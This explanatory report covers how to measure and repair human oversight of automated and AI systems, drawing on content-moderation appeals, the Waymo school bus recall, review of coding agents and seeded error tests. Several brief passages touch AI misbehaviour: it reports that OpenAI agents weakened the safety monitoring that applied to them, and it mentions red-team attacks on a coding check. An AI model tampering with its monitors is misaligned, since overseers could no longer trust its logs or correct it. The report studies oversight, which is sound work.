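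To choose between the two accounts, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions occurred in automatically approved sessions, how many of them the user stopped, and how long after the first visible sign. Experienced users' supervision is better targeted if they stop a larger share than less experienced users do, and soon enough to limit the harm; a smaller share would mean they supervise less. It would also help to know whether the agent's window was visible at the time. Until such data exist, it is safer to assume that experienced users supervise less, because people who were asked to approve commands missed most of the dangerous ones, even though the agent stopped and showed them each one.

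A person monitoring a system also needs information that doesn't depend on that system. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring that applied to them, and a person who relies on a log the agent can alter has no protection against that. Dependence can also be a problem without any tampering. In Tempe, the alert came late because it relied on the same software that had failed to recognise a pedestrian. Volvo's braking system had its own sensors and could have produced a different reading.

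### Live streams

A moderator watching a live video has to cut it off before viewers see something harmful. Without a delay, the moderator can't do this for a sudden act, because viewers see it at the same moment. A ten-second delay gives one attentive person watching one stream a realistic chance of cutting it off in time.

The advantage soon disappears if the moderator has many streams to watch. Someone who checks 20 streams in rotation, for three seconds each, returns to each stream once a minute. On average, they could notice a problem only after about half a minute, which is three times the delay. They can still limit how many people see a stream that continues for an hour, but to keep the first few seconds from airing, a platform would need a longer delay or far fewer streams per person.

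## Post-hoc audit: correcting after the fact

A moderator watching a live stream has seconds to act. Someone who reviews the recording the next day can watch it twice, look up the rule and ask a colleague, but the audience has already seen it. A later review can still reduce harm in three ways. The auditor can reverse the decision, for example by restoring a post or reopening an account. The organisation can use the findings to change the system so that it stops making the same error. And people who expect an audit may be more careful.

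Reversing a decision helps only the person whose case it was, while changing the system helps everyone who comes later but not those it has already hurt. Deterrence is the hardest of these effects to demonstrate, because it consists of errors that never happen.

### Harm before the fix

While an auditor is looking for a fault, the system keeps making the same error:

**harm before the fix = harm per day × (days to find the fault + days to fix it)**

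Suppose a software update makes the bank's agent close three wrong accounts a day. If an auditor needs 20 days to notice and the engineers need another 10 to repair the software, 90 customers lose access to their money. If the bank stops the agent from closing accounts as soon as the auditor reports the fault, the total falls to 60, even though the repair still takes 10 days.

An audit's value also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. The bank can reopen 90 accounts and apologise. If the agent had sent 90 payments to fraudsters instead, much of the money might be gone before the audit began.

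An audit can sometimes prevent irreversible harm too, if the fault usually causes harmless errors first. A driverless car that runs a stop signal hits nobody most of the time, and each such violation gives an auditor a chance to find the fault before a collision.

### What a sample can find

Auditors rarely have time to examine everything. If they draw a random share *f* of all cases, recognise the fault with probability *d* when they see it, and the fault occurs *k* times, then

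**chance of finding the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ**

Each occurrence has a probability *fd* of being both sampled and recognised, so the auditor misses all *k* of them with probability (1 − *fd*)ᵏ. The table assumes a 1% sample and an auditor who recognises 80% of the faults they see. The last column matters because an auditor who finds a fault only once may take it for a one-off.

| Times the fault occurs | Chance of finding it at least once | Chance of finding it at least twice |
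|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 55% | 19% |
| 500 | 98% | 91% |

A small sample can therefore reveal a pattern, but it will almost certainly miss a single event. An auditor who read a tenth of all cases would still miss a one-time disaster 92% of the time.

The two formulas are connected because a fault that takes longer to find does more harm. With the 1% sample, a fault is first found after 125 occurrences on average. At three wrong closures a day, that takes about six weeks, so the 20 days in the bank example would be lucky.

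The formula also assumes that each occurrence gives the auditor a new chance to recognise the fault. If the auditor doesn't know the rule that the system is breaking, *d* is close to zero every time, and a larger sample only adds more cases that look fine to the auditor.

The same arithmetic limits deterrence. If a clerk carelessly approves one harmful action, the audit has a 0.8% chance of revealing it, which is probably too low to deter carelessness. An audit would almost certainly catch a clerk who approves everything unread for a year, but this deters carelessness only if the audit takes place and somebody acts on the result. Uber had cameras in its cars, but supervisors seldom checked the video, and the cameras didn't deter the operator in Tempe.

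Complaints give auditors another way to find errors. A customer whose account disappears will probably call the bank, so complaints can reveal a single serious event that a random sample would miss. They won't reveal errors that nobody notices, or those that benefit the person who could have complained.

### 165 million appeals

The largest public record of complaints about automated decisions comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms that gives users a right to contest moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The audit had a real effect for the people who got a post or an account back.

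The 30% figure covers only decisions that someone contested, so it does not mean that platforms get 30% of all their decisions wrong.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 50 | 400 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 25 | 40 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 58 | 93 |
| **Reversal rate among appeals** | **30%** | **30%** |
| **Error rate among removals** | **5%** | **40%** |

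Platform B makes eight times as many errors, but only a tenth of its wronged users appeal, perhaps because the form is hard to find. If B improved the form, it would reverse more decisions and might look worse, although its users would be better off. Real platforms also misjudge some appeals, which further separates the reversal rate from the error rate. Estimating the error rate requires a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody contested.

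Users who disagree with a platform can also take the dispute to an independent settlement body, usually for free. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covered Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. According to its *Transparency Report*, it received more than 24,000 disputes in that period, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions.

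In 7,378 of those decisions, or 72%, the platform did not supply the disputed content. The centre then usually decides for the user by default, without judging whether the platform was right. When it could review the content, it overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193, an overturn rate of 59%. Counting the default decisions as overturned would raise the rate to 88%, but most of the increase would reflect missing evidence.

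| Type of dispute | Decisions after reviewing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left up reported content | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The evidence is thinnest for account suspensions, which can cost people their income. The centre received the content for fewer than 3% of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. Some platforms said they couldn't locate it. The 59% is also hard to generalise, because users chose which decisions to dispute and platforms chose which content the centre saw. If platforms mostly sent material that supported their decisions, the true overturn rate for these disputes would be higher.

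A favourable ruling may not change anything either, because the rulings aren't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok handled content as another body, User Rights, had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta did so in around 13%. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, but the gap between the two platforms is too large to dismiss. Even when a user had a good case against Meta, the audit usually failed at the last link of the catch rate, an intervention that takes effect.

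Delay also weakens post-hoc audit. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to reach a decision. A photographer can still benefit from having an artistic picture restored after two months, but restoring a candidate's post after the election is too late to help the candidate.

The disputes could also help platforms change their systems. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of the 1,433 disputes (70%) it reviewed about reported hate speech that had stayed up. A platform could check whether those cases share a language, a target group or a phrase that its classifier scores too low. Eder and colleagues suggest using such rulings to adjust automated thresholds and retrain moderators, but give no example of a platform that has done so.

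They also describe how the proceedings might deter careless moderation. Platforms pay for them, so better moderation would save fees, and regulators may ask questions if a platform's figures differ from a settlement body's. This deterrent is probably weak, because the settlement bodies have handled tens of thousands of disputes, while eight large platforms reported 630 million moderation actions in the second half of 2025 alone. A platform that treats the fees as a minor expense has little reason to become more careful.

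### Who decides a complaint?

Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule doesn't cover the original decision, so a classifier may remove a post without any human involvement, as long as a person helps audit the removal if someone complains.

The word "solely" leaves the same gap as it does in Article 22 of the GDPR. A platform could have a language model draft each answer and an employee confirm it with a click. It is debatable whether "supervision" even requires someone to look at each complaint, or only to manage the system that answers them.

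Human review is possible despite the number of appeals. 165 million appeals over two years is about 226,000 a day. If each took a minute, about 470 people working eight hours a day without a break could decide them all. If each took five minutes, it would take about 2,350 people. The platforms in the EU could together afford either number, though a platform that can afford human review may still not provide it.

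Outsiders have little means of checking platforms' moderation. Platforms publish periodic transparency reports and send a record of each moderation action to a public EU database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two sources for eight platforms after the European Commission standardised the reports. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their database records. X submitted half of its records more than 30 days after the moderation decision.

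Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues review found such a conflict over automation. X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, but their database entries described the actions as not fully automated. If readers can't tell from the public record whether a machine made the original decision, the record is a poor basis for judging what a person contributed to the appeal. The database also describes each action but doesn't include the post, so nobody can use it to judge the case again.

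Compliance with Article 20 is therefore mostly unknown. A regulator could learn more by asking a platform for a random sample of complaints, along with how long each reviewer spent, what they saw and how often they departed from an automated suggestion. The 30% reversal rate doesn't show that people reviewed the complaints, because software can reverse decisions too.

### The school bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that an audit can change a system, and that it is hard to tell whether the change was enough. Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the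 car would drive on while the stop arm was still out.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known violation caused by the fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such violations and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
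| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix early |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass stopped school buses in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Fifty-six days passed between the first known violation and the end of the rollout. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The recall changed no cars, because all 3,067 already had the new software when Waymo filed it, but it put the fault and the repair on a public record that regulators could compare with later incidents.

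Much of the evidence came from outside the company. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the agency began with a single incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. The sampling formula supports this reasoning, since an observer who sees only a small share of events and still finds an incident should suspect many more.

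In Austin, the school district had a much larger sample. NTSB notes that the bus in the January incident carried cameras that record any vehicle passing its stop arms. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the director of NHTSA's defects office, cites 19 incidents that the district had documented by late November. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The cameras gave the district evidence that didn't depend on Waymo's software detecting its own mistake.

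The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. That would have reduced the daily harm immediately, whatever was wrong with the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused because it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. For two other faults in 2026, Waymo restricted its service while it worked on a repair. According to NHTSA, the company tightened weather limits after finding that its cars might drive into standing water, and restricted freeway driving because of a fault involving closed construction zones.

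The violations continued after the fix. The district reported five more in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. The Washington Times (2025) reports at least three after the rollout. NHTSA now says most of the incidents it has identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the repair.

That finding may be less bad than it sounds. The period before the fix lasted about two months, and the period after it may cover most of a school year, with more cars on the road. Suppose 40 violations happened in the 8 weeks before the fix and 60 in the 24 school weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have halved. The real totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026),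 so outsiders can't do this calculation. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue one.

Even if the rate fell by half, the remaining cases would need explaining. On 12 January, the car passed the bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. A repair to the software's judgement about blocking buses could work perfectly and still not prevent that. The October audit had found only one of the causes of the harmful outcome. An organisation that closes an audit when engineers install a fix won't discover that other causes remain, so it needs to keep counting the outcome itself, in this case cars passing stopped school buses, for long enough to see whether the rate falls.

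### Reading an agent's finished work

Programmers who let a coding agent run without approval prompts often rely on checking the result. This audit can happen while most of the harm is still reversible. If the agent submits its work as a pull request, the changes don't reach the product until someone merges them. Reviewing the pull request is therefore both an audit of the agent's finished session and an approval gate for the product. The review can't undo anything the agent did during the session, such as deleting a database.

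For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched the agents work, and they talked about reviewing finished output more than any other kind of oversight. Some were strict, including one who reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions that depend on someone knowing exactly how the code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

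Several found the agent's code harder to check than their own. They hadn't written it, so they understood it only superficially, and there was a lot of it. When they asked the agent to correct something, they had to read everything again, because it might have changed other parts as well. They coped by taking four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
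- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations or its summary of the changes.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One shipped a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. One participant argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That might work for a function with a precise specification. But tests detect only what their author thought to check, and tests written by the agent may repeat its misunderstanding of the task. Plans and summaries have the same weakness because the system under review writes them.

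The interviews date from mid-2025, and 12 of the participants worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews can show how experienced people check an agent's work, but not how many errors those people miss. The participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, and larger tasks would leave them more to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company met the target in ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

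| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The shares show only part of the change, because there were about 3,100 pull requests afterwards for every 1,000 before. The number with a written human comment rose from about 390 to 650, so people were doing more visible reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 110 to 990.

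The loss of these reviews doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after merging AI-written code. The lost reviews may not have been catching much, in which case the company gave up little, or the damage may take longer to appear. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain.

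The measure has another problem as evidence about oversight, because someone has to notice a fault before they can undo the change that caused it. If people read less code, they may find fewer faults, so the share of reversals could stay flat while the number of faults grows.

Code review also spreads knowledge through a team, so its value doesn't depend only on the errors it catches. The study gives some reason to think it still spreads knowledge when people take part. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. But silent approvals, which leave no record that the reviewer learned anything, roughly doubled for the typical reviewer, while commented reviews stayed at about three a month.

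Reviewers can also use what they learn to improve the agent's later work. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues keep a file of standing instructions for the agent, which they revise as they go, or a list of things it must never delete. A reviewer who adds a rule against a recurring mistake changes the system, rather than only correcting each case by hand.

He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A company could also replace some of its silent approvals with a careful reading of a small random sample. If reviewers read 5% of pull requests and recognised 60% of the faults in them, they would have a 95% chance of finding a mistake that occurred 100 times, but only a 3% chance of finding one that occurred once. A change that could erase customers'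 data should therefore still get a careful human review before anyone merges it.

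## Measuring whether a human role changes outcomes

A company that keeps human review for its riskiest changes still has to find out whether the review stops anything. It usually has an approval rate, because the software records every click, but that rate alone proves little.

### Two reviewers who approve 97%

Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. The first rejects 30 at random and catches 0.3 dangerous requests on average. The second reads the requests, also rejects 30, and catches 9. Both approve 97% of requests, the same rate Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code.

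Signal detection theory can tell these reviewers apart. A hit is a dangerous request that the reviewer rejects, and a false alarm is a harmless request that the reviewer rejects. Sensitivity is d′ from the research on long watches, the gap between z(hit rate) and z(false alarm rate). Response bias measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer wants before rejecting:

**response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]**

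A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means they object readily. The table adds a third reviewer, who has the same sensitivity as the careful one but objects more readily.

| | Random | Careful | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 10 | 0.3 (3%) | 9 (90%) | 9.8 (98%) |
| False alarms, out of 990 | 29.7 (3%) | 21 (2.1%) | 103 (10.4%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
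| Response bias, c | 1.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 89% |

The cautious reviewer catches less than one extra error and wrongly overrides the AI about 82 more times. A manager who tells staff to reject more will probably get this result, and the lower approval rate will look like better oversight.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models as overseers. One hypothesis in *Beyond Accuracy* is that a longer record of an agent's steps makes the overseer reject more work, including correct work, without necessarily reducing its ability to tell correct work from incorrect work (d′). An organisation that gives human reviewers longer logs should check for the same pattern.

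### Trace one rejection

Measurement should start with the easiest test, which is whether rejecting an action stops it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends following a proposed action through to its effects in a contained copy of the system, so that a failed test does no damage. A reviewer rejects the action, and the tester checks whether anything runs. The tester then lets a request time out, reuses an old approval, changes an action after approval, switches off each component the gate depends on, and tries to reach the same result by another route.

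Jarmak's own approval queue failed this kind of audit because scripts could skip waiting for a person's approval when components were missing. In another of Jarmak's systems, a check stopped enforcing its rule because a program it needed wasn't installed. Both cases come from one engineer's systems, so they don't show how common such failures are. But if rejected actions run anyway, the catch rate is zero however good the reviewer is, so measuring anything else is pointless until someone fixes the approval step.

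The same test works for other roles. A tester can press the stop button given to a passive monitor and count how many more actions the agent completes, or reverse an account closure and check whether the customer can log in.

### Estimate coverage

To estimate coverage, someone has to look for harmful actions among those that no person saw. In the bank's exception handling, 50 actions a week go to a specialist and 950 do not. Suppose an auditor reads a random 200 of the 950 and finds 3 harmful ones, which suggests about 14 among all 950. If the specialist's queue contained 5 harmful actions, the specialist received about 5 of 19, so coverage is about 26%.

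This estimate is very rough. Finding 3 in 200 is compatible with about 3 to 41 harmful actions among the 950, so coverage could be from 11% to 63%. If the bank repeats the exercise for four weeks and gets the same results each time, the range narrows to about 17–40%. The bank should also reread everything in the specialist's queue, because counting only the harmful actions the specialist reported would leave out the ones the specialist missed.

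### Plant known errors

Real errors are usually too rare for an evaluator to measure how often reviewers catch them. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. An ordinary sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would lower the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

A seeded error test places known errors among real cases to measure how many the reviewers catch. The tester should plant them at irregular times, in the usual format and at a low rate, because people notice errors more reliably when errors are common. The test must include several kinds of error, especially the most harmful ones. The organisation also needs to count wrongful overrides separately, which it can do by having someone re-examine the real cases that reviewers rejected.

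The margin of error depends on the number of planted errors:

**margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Here *p* is the share that reviewers caught and *n* is the number planted. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points.

The formula fails when reviewers catch every error, because it gives a margin of error of zero. In that case, the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

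| Errors planted, all caught | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A small team can start with about 30 planted errors. If reviewers catch half of them, the margin of error is 18 percentage points either way, which is enough to distinguish a poor gate from a good one. To narrow the margin to 10 points, the team needs about 100. At the bank, planting ten errors a week among 1,000 proposals would produce 30 in three weeks and 100 in ten weeks. The team can detect a very poor gate sooner, because a reviewer who misses 8 of the first 10 almost certainly misses more than 40% overall.

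These figures are calculated as if every planted error were a separate trial. Testing one clerk with thirty errors provides a lot of evidence about that clerk but little about the rest of the team.

A seeded test can also measure how well post-hoc audits catch errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers had one hour to search a research paper written by an AI agent for errors, 36 of which had been planted. This design provides many trials per person in a short time, but a document with 36 errors is unlike most real work, and people who find several early will probably look harder for the rest.

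### Add a blind second review

A test with planted errors covers only the errors people think of. To find others, a second person can decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the system's answer or the first reviewer's, but that person should see the whole task. In *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, two annotators examined pages that appeared only in the harmful version of a task. They found a risk in the page alone in just 2 of 144 judgments, but after seeing the harmful tasks in full, neither would have carried them out as asked.

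The first reviewer can also record an answer before seeing the system's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method to count how often people who disagree with an AI system switch to its answer when it is right and when it is wrong. If both rates are high, the reviewer is following the system rather than checking it.

Agreement between two reviewers can mislead as much as an approval rate. If both approve everything, they agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

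**κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5, and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but because each passes 90% of the items, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa is therefore only 0.44.

A high kappa doesn't prove that either reviewer is right. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. Someone therefore has to investigate a few of the cases where the reviewers agree, as well as those where they disagree.

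### Compare outcomes with and without the person

The most direct evidence comes from randomly assigning cases to be handled with or without the human step and comparing the harm that follows. Gaube and colleagues describe a demanding standard for oversight, which requires the person and the system together to do better than either alone. Testing this would require a third group of cases that people decide without the system.

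Such a trial can take a long time. The gate clerk in the original example stops a fifth of the bank's harmful proposals, which lowers the share of proposals that cause harm from 2% to 1.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the bank would need about 17,000 proposals in each group, or roughly 35 weeks of work. It would also have to remove human review from half of the proposals, which is hard to justify for large transfers that can't be reversed.

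A method that takes less work is to review only the proposals the clerk rejects or alters, because those are the only cases where an approval gate directly changes the outcome. In the example, there are 24 a week. A blind panel could examine them and estimate how much harm the clerk prevented and how much the wrongful overrides caused. This method misses indirect effects, such as colleagues giving the agent riskier instructions because they expect the clerk to catch any problems. A trial that removes the clerk from whole branches of the bank could detect these effects.

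Testing outcomes costs much more than a checklist of yes-or-no questions about training and stop buttons. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) warns that empirical tests need specialist skills and may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff. It suggests combining the two approaches, for example by testing only when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it would miss flawed roles that clearly pass the checklist, as the approval gate in Anthropic's experiment would have.

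### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have used a version of the seeded error test for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) reports that images are typically added to 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

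Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so projection scores partly reflect the ability to detect real items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

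But projected threats also make screeners look better than they are. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. One reason may be that some projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged 34% of them unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay where no attacker would hide it. A follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), found that threats lying at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to spot. The effect was small. Without such images, the miss rate at that airport would have risen from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

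The airport's system also counted mistaken threat reports together with the many bags that screeners rejected for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid. Without a separate count of false alarms, Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate sensitivity or response bias, and some of the differences between screeners may reflect caution rather than skill.

Airports also hope that projected threats will keep screeners alert, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners found more banned objects when these were common, and the improvement carried over when the objects became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven remedies for missed rare targets and found that only bursts of frequent targets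 with feedback worked. These bursts also increased false alarms.

Chen and Howe hoped to use the same idea in breast screening. In their laboratory experiments, volunteers searched images for a rare target that appeared in 4% of them. Adding images that always contained the target raised that share to 44%. The researchers compared this method with having two people read every image. In the more realistic experiment, the extra targets increased both hits and false alarms but left sensitivity, the ability to tell images with a target from those without, about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

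Targets were far more common in these experiments than projected threats are at airports, so a rate of 1–4% may have little effect on alertness. But an organisation that runs a seeded test for a month and then stops can't assume reviewers will keep performing at the measured level. Continuous testing avoids this problem.

### When the test misleads

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors. If every fake transfer goes to the same invented company, a clerk will soon catch all of them without getting better at spotting fraud. Buser and colleagues found that detection of projected threats rose over the four years. Although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the images. A bank can base its planted errors on real incidents, change the details and retire each error after use.

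An organization that trains human reviewers on planted errors should keep some errors out of the training and test the reviewers on those afterward. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code in a similar way. It shared one set of successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen the check, then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had never seen.

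Planted errors are often easier to recognise than real ones, because the person who writes them has to be sure that they are errors. The detection rate for planted errors is therefore usually higher than the rate for real ones, so an organisation should treat a good result more cautiously than a bad one.

A live test must not cause the harm it measures. Anthropic's experiment avoided this by changing only the text of a prompt. The bank can use invented accounts, and a platform can show a planted post to the moderator without publishing it. Moderators already see disturbing material, so the platform could reuse posts from past queues instead of writing new threats. Nobody should stage a hazard for a driver on a public road, but a robotaxi company can show its remote staff recordings of stopped school buses and check their answers.

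Reviewers also deserve to know that tests happen. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the extra targets because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists, and the airport's screeners knew about the monitoring too. An organisation can announce the programme without revealing which cases are tests.

A team that plants errors to test its reviewers should be slow to penalise individuals, because early results are better evidence about the role than about any person in it. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed 93 to 189 projected threats in a half-year before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 80%, which took 159 to 324 projected threats. A team that plants ten errors a week among five reviewers would need about a year and a half to reach 159 for each reviewer.

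### Decisions without an agreed answer

A seeded test needs errors that everyone accepts as errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that no system can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once. People can likewise disagree about whether a bitter joke is hate speech, so planting that joke as a "known error" would only measure whether the moderator agrees with the person who wrote the test.

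A platform can ask several people to judge each post independently under its written rules, and plant only the posts on which they all agree. The resulting detection rate applies to clear violations, not to the disputed posts that may take up most of a moderator's time. For disputed posts, the platform can measure consistency by showing the same moderator a similar post weeks later, or by comparing decisions about equivalent posts aimed at different groups. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, but a moderator who makes opposite decisions about equivalent posts is not applying any standard.

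People may also agree on the main decision while disagreeing about details. The two *SEAM* annotators always declined the harmful tasks, but their agreement on how to decline, for example by refusing or by stopping to ask, was low (kappa = 0.32). A test of that role could fairly count either response as a catch. A platform could likewise count a threat as caught whether the moderator removes it or refers it to a specialist, as long as it stays hidden in the meantime.

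### Figures to request

A buyer, regulator or manager can ask for the following figures. Each should come with the number of cases it is based on, the date and the version of the system.

| Figure | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Results of rejecting a test action by every route | Whether a "no" stops the action |
| Time from the person's decision to its effect | Whether interventions arrive before the harm |
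| Harmful cases in a random sample of those no person saw | Coverage |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught, by type and severity | Detection, probably on the optimistic side |
| The same figure early and late in a shift | Whether attention fades |
| Errors that reviewers noticed but let through | Whether pressure or extra work stops people from acting |
| Share of rejections that a blind panel considers wrong | Wrongful overrides |
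| How often reviewers adopt the system's right and wrong answers | Whether they check the system or follow it |
| Agreement between two blind reviewers, with kappa | Whether the cases have an agreed answer, but not whether either reviewer is right |
| Harm per 1,000 cases with and without the human step, assigned at random | The net effect of the role |
| Approval rate and typical time per decision | Warning signs only: two seconds is too short to read a long request, but two minutes doesn't prove that anyone read it |

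## Repairing or replacing a role that fails

Once an organisation has measured a role, it can repair the step that lowers the catch rate most, which for the bank's gate clerk is detection.

### Helping reviewers recognise harm

One common suggestion is to ask people for fewer decisions. Yan's trial partly tested this and found no improvement in how often people blocked overreaching actions. In one group, a model let routine actions through and sent the rest to the user, so participants answered 10 prompts instead of 18. All seven overreaching actions were among the 10, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them, compared with 59.6% in the group that answered every prompt. A session of 18 actions is probably too short to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help over a working day.

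Evidence on larger decisions is also scarce. Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, not harm. In their preliminary interviews, seven of eight people disliked checking only at the end. One complained of having to search the whole record for a mistake that an earlier question might have prevented.

Reviewers can also commit to a judgement before they see the system's. In trials summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when each task was a single decision. But three techniques of this kind failed in a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. The approach suits content moderation, where the interface can hide the model's label until the moderator has decided. It suits coding agents less well, because programmers have no prior opinion about a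 command they would not have thought of. A programmer could instead list the folders a task should change and let software flag changes anywhere else.

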